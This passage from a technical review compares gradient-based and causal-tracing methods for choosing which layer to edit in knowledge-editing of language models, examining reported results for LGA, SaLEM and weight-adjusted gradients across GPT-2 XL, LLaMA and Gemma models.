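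Datta and colleagues also cite *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) as a reason to prefer layers with a large gradient for the new answer. That study's most successful gradient rule divided the norm of the gradient by the norm of the weights and used the result to set a learning rate for each part of the network. The study tested the rule on image classifiers facing changes such as corrupted pictures. On one set of corrupted images, the rule reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 82.8% for trying each block and keeping the best. This is some support for using gradients to choose layers, but the study used a different quantity and tested a different task.

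So the case for LGA has to rest on its results.

### Results with ROME and its relatives

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL with R-ROME. Locality is the share of tokens on other prompts that the edit leaves unchanged, and the overall score averages the measures available for each dataset.

| Layer chosen by | WikiBio, rewrite | WikiBio, locality | WikiBio, overall | zsRE, rewrite | zsRE, overall |
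|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.569 | 0.717 | 0.967 | 0.694 |
| SaLEM | 0.406 | 0.256 | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.572 |
| LGA | 0.748 | 0.559 | 0.733 | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Chance (mean of three random layers) | – | – | – | 0.854 | 0.635 |

On zsRE, SaLEM did worse than picking layers at random. On WikiBio, editing the layer it chose gave low locality and low rewrite accuracy, so the edits damaged other answers and often failed to produce the new one.

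The overall scores for zsRE are not quite consistent. SaLEM's 0.572 is the plain average of its four measures, but the other three methods' scores are lower than their plain averages, which are 0.789 for causal tracing, 0.808 for LGA and 0.724 for random layers. Using plain averages for all four methods keeps the order the same but puts SaLEM further behind.

LGA's advantage over causal tracing was much smaller. Datta and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 XL with three editors: ROME, R-ROME and EMMET (a related method for batches of edits). Averaged across the editors and datasets, LGA's overall score was 1.94% higher. With EMMET on WikiBio, it was lower, at 0.671 compared with 0.692.

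LGA also missed much of the possible improvement over causal tracing. The best fixed layer for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio had a rewrite accuracy of 0.826, and a search on the proxy edits found that layer. LGA closed 43% of the gap in rewrite accuracy between causal tracing and the best fixed layer. Its overall score was 0.733, compared with 0.717 for causal tracing and 0.808 for the search on the proxy edits.

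In Gemma3-12B, the gains were larger, but the edits disturbed other facts more. On zsRE, LGA raised rewrite accuracy from 0.858 to 0.954 compared with causal tracing, while locality fell from 0.942 to 0.774. The overall score still rose, because it weights locality and rewrite accuracy equally. Someone who cares most about leaving other facts unchanged would choose the layer found by causal tracing.

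SaLEM did work well in some settings. On WikiRecent, a dataset of recently changed facts, it beat both LGA and causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with all three editors, though its lead over LGA was about one percentage point or less. On WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, its rewrite accuracy was 0.815, almost the same as LGA's 0.812 and well above causal tracing's 0.682. Because SaLEM can work this well in one model and fail badly in another, it is risky to use without testing its chosen layer on a few real edits.

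Activation gradients led to a poor choice of layer in a small test in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Chun and Hur, 2024). Integrated gradients on the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL pointed to layer 1, while causal tracing pointed to layer 17. ROME edits on zsRE had a reliability of 65.58 at layer 1 and 99.88 at layer 17.

### Leaving out the old gradient

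To check whether the old answer's gradient helps, Datta and colleagues replaced the inner product with the plain norm of the new answer's gradient. They tested this version on WikiBio with R-ROME:

| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.717 | 0.796 | 0.668 |
| SaLEM | 0.494 | 0.782 | 0.763 |
| Norm of the new gradient | 0.494 | 0.817 | 0.760 |
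| LGA | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.760 |

These are overall scores. The norm's results match SaLEM's to four decimal places on every measure in GPT-2 XL, and they match LGA's in the other two models, so the rules almost certainly chose the same layers in those cases.

Datta and colleagues report that LGA improved on SaLEM by about 13.3% on average, while the norm improved on it by only 1.6%, and they conclude that the interaction between the old and new answers is important. But the whole difference between LGA and the norm comes from GPT-2 XL. In the other two models, the old gradient changed nothing. The ablation therefore shows one case, on one dataset, in which the inner product avoided a very bad layer.

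It would also help to know how much LGA's results depend on removing outlying layers. That filter could exclude a layer that has huge gradients on almost any text, whatever the scoring rule. Testing SaLEM, the norm and the inner product with and without the filter would separate the filter's effect from that of the scoring rule.

### Multiplying gradients by weights

In July 2026, the same researchers proposed another rule. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by

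−weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. It is attribution patching applied to a weight, with zero as the replacement. In the two-neuron model, the scores for "Paris" have sizes of 0.32 for neuron A and 0.80 for neuron B. B still ranks first, but its score is only 2.5 times as large as A's, while its gradient is 50 times as large.

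The weight-adjusted gradient has a practical advantage over the other rules because it doesn't change in the earlier example, where an MLP block's second matrix is divided by 10 and the first is multiplied by 10 to compensate. The second matrix's SaLEM score and gradient norm grow tenfold. Its LGA score grows a hundredfold because LGA multiplies two gradients. The ratio of gradient norm to weight norm from the surgical fine-tuning study also grows a hundredfold.

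Datta and colleagues choose a layer using only the new answer's gradient. They average each weight's score over the proxy edits, rank all the weights by the absolute value of that average, and pick the MLP layer whose weights have the highest average rank. Using ranks prevents a few enormous values from deciding the outcome. Averaging before taking the absolute value gives little importance to weights whose scores are positive for some facts and negative for others, since those scores cancel.

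Across four datasets, again with R-ROME, this rule gave an overall score 3.38% higher on average than causal tracing did, but almost all of the gain came from Gemma3-12B. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the score rose by about 0.3% on zsRE and on WikiCounterFact, stayed the same on WikiRecent and fell by 1.3% on WikiBio.

The comparison doesn't include LGA or SaLEM. But causal tracing has the same overall score, 0.7508, in both papers for Gemma3-12B on zsRE, so the other results are probably comparable. The weight-adjusted rule scored 0.810 and LGA 0.782, while the best fixed layer scored 0.826. One model and one dataset aren't enough to rank the two rules.

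### Other editors and other edits

ROME, R-ROME and EMMET all base their edits on the subject's last token, whereas the weight gradient is a sum over every token. A layer can therefore have a large gradient because of other tokens, which may be one reason gradient size is an unreliable guide to which layer these methods should edit.

Mishra and colleagues designed SaLEM for MEND, which uses the gradients from every token. On a fact-checking task with a 12-layer BERT model, MEND's edit accuracy was 0.89 when it edited the bottom three layers and 0.99 when it edited the top three. Mishra and colleagues also reached 0.99 by editing only the layer SaLEM chose, which shows that MEND can work well when it edits only one layer. However, they report no results for any other single layer, so a neighbouring one might have worked just as well.

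They also compared SaLEM with ROME on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. Both succeeded on every edited prompt, and SaLEM scored slightly higher on rewordings (0.967 compared with 0.964). But the two methods differ in the editor as well as the layer, and the comparison leaves out neighbouring subjects, where MEND did worst in Meng and colleagues' tests.

The proxy edits need to resemble the intended edits. When Datta and colleagues took the layer that worked best on one dataset's proxy edits and used it on another dataset, rewrite accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But when they chose the layer on CounterFact and used it on WikiBio, rewrite accuracy fell from 0.984 to 0.840 in LLaMA2-7B and from 0.852 to 0.681 in Gemma3-12B.

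The two papers by Datta and colleagues test editing on four models in total, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Neither paper tests its rule with MEND or any other trained editor.
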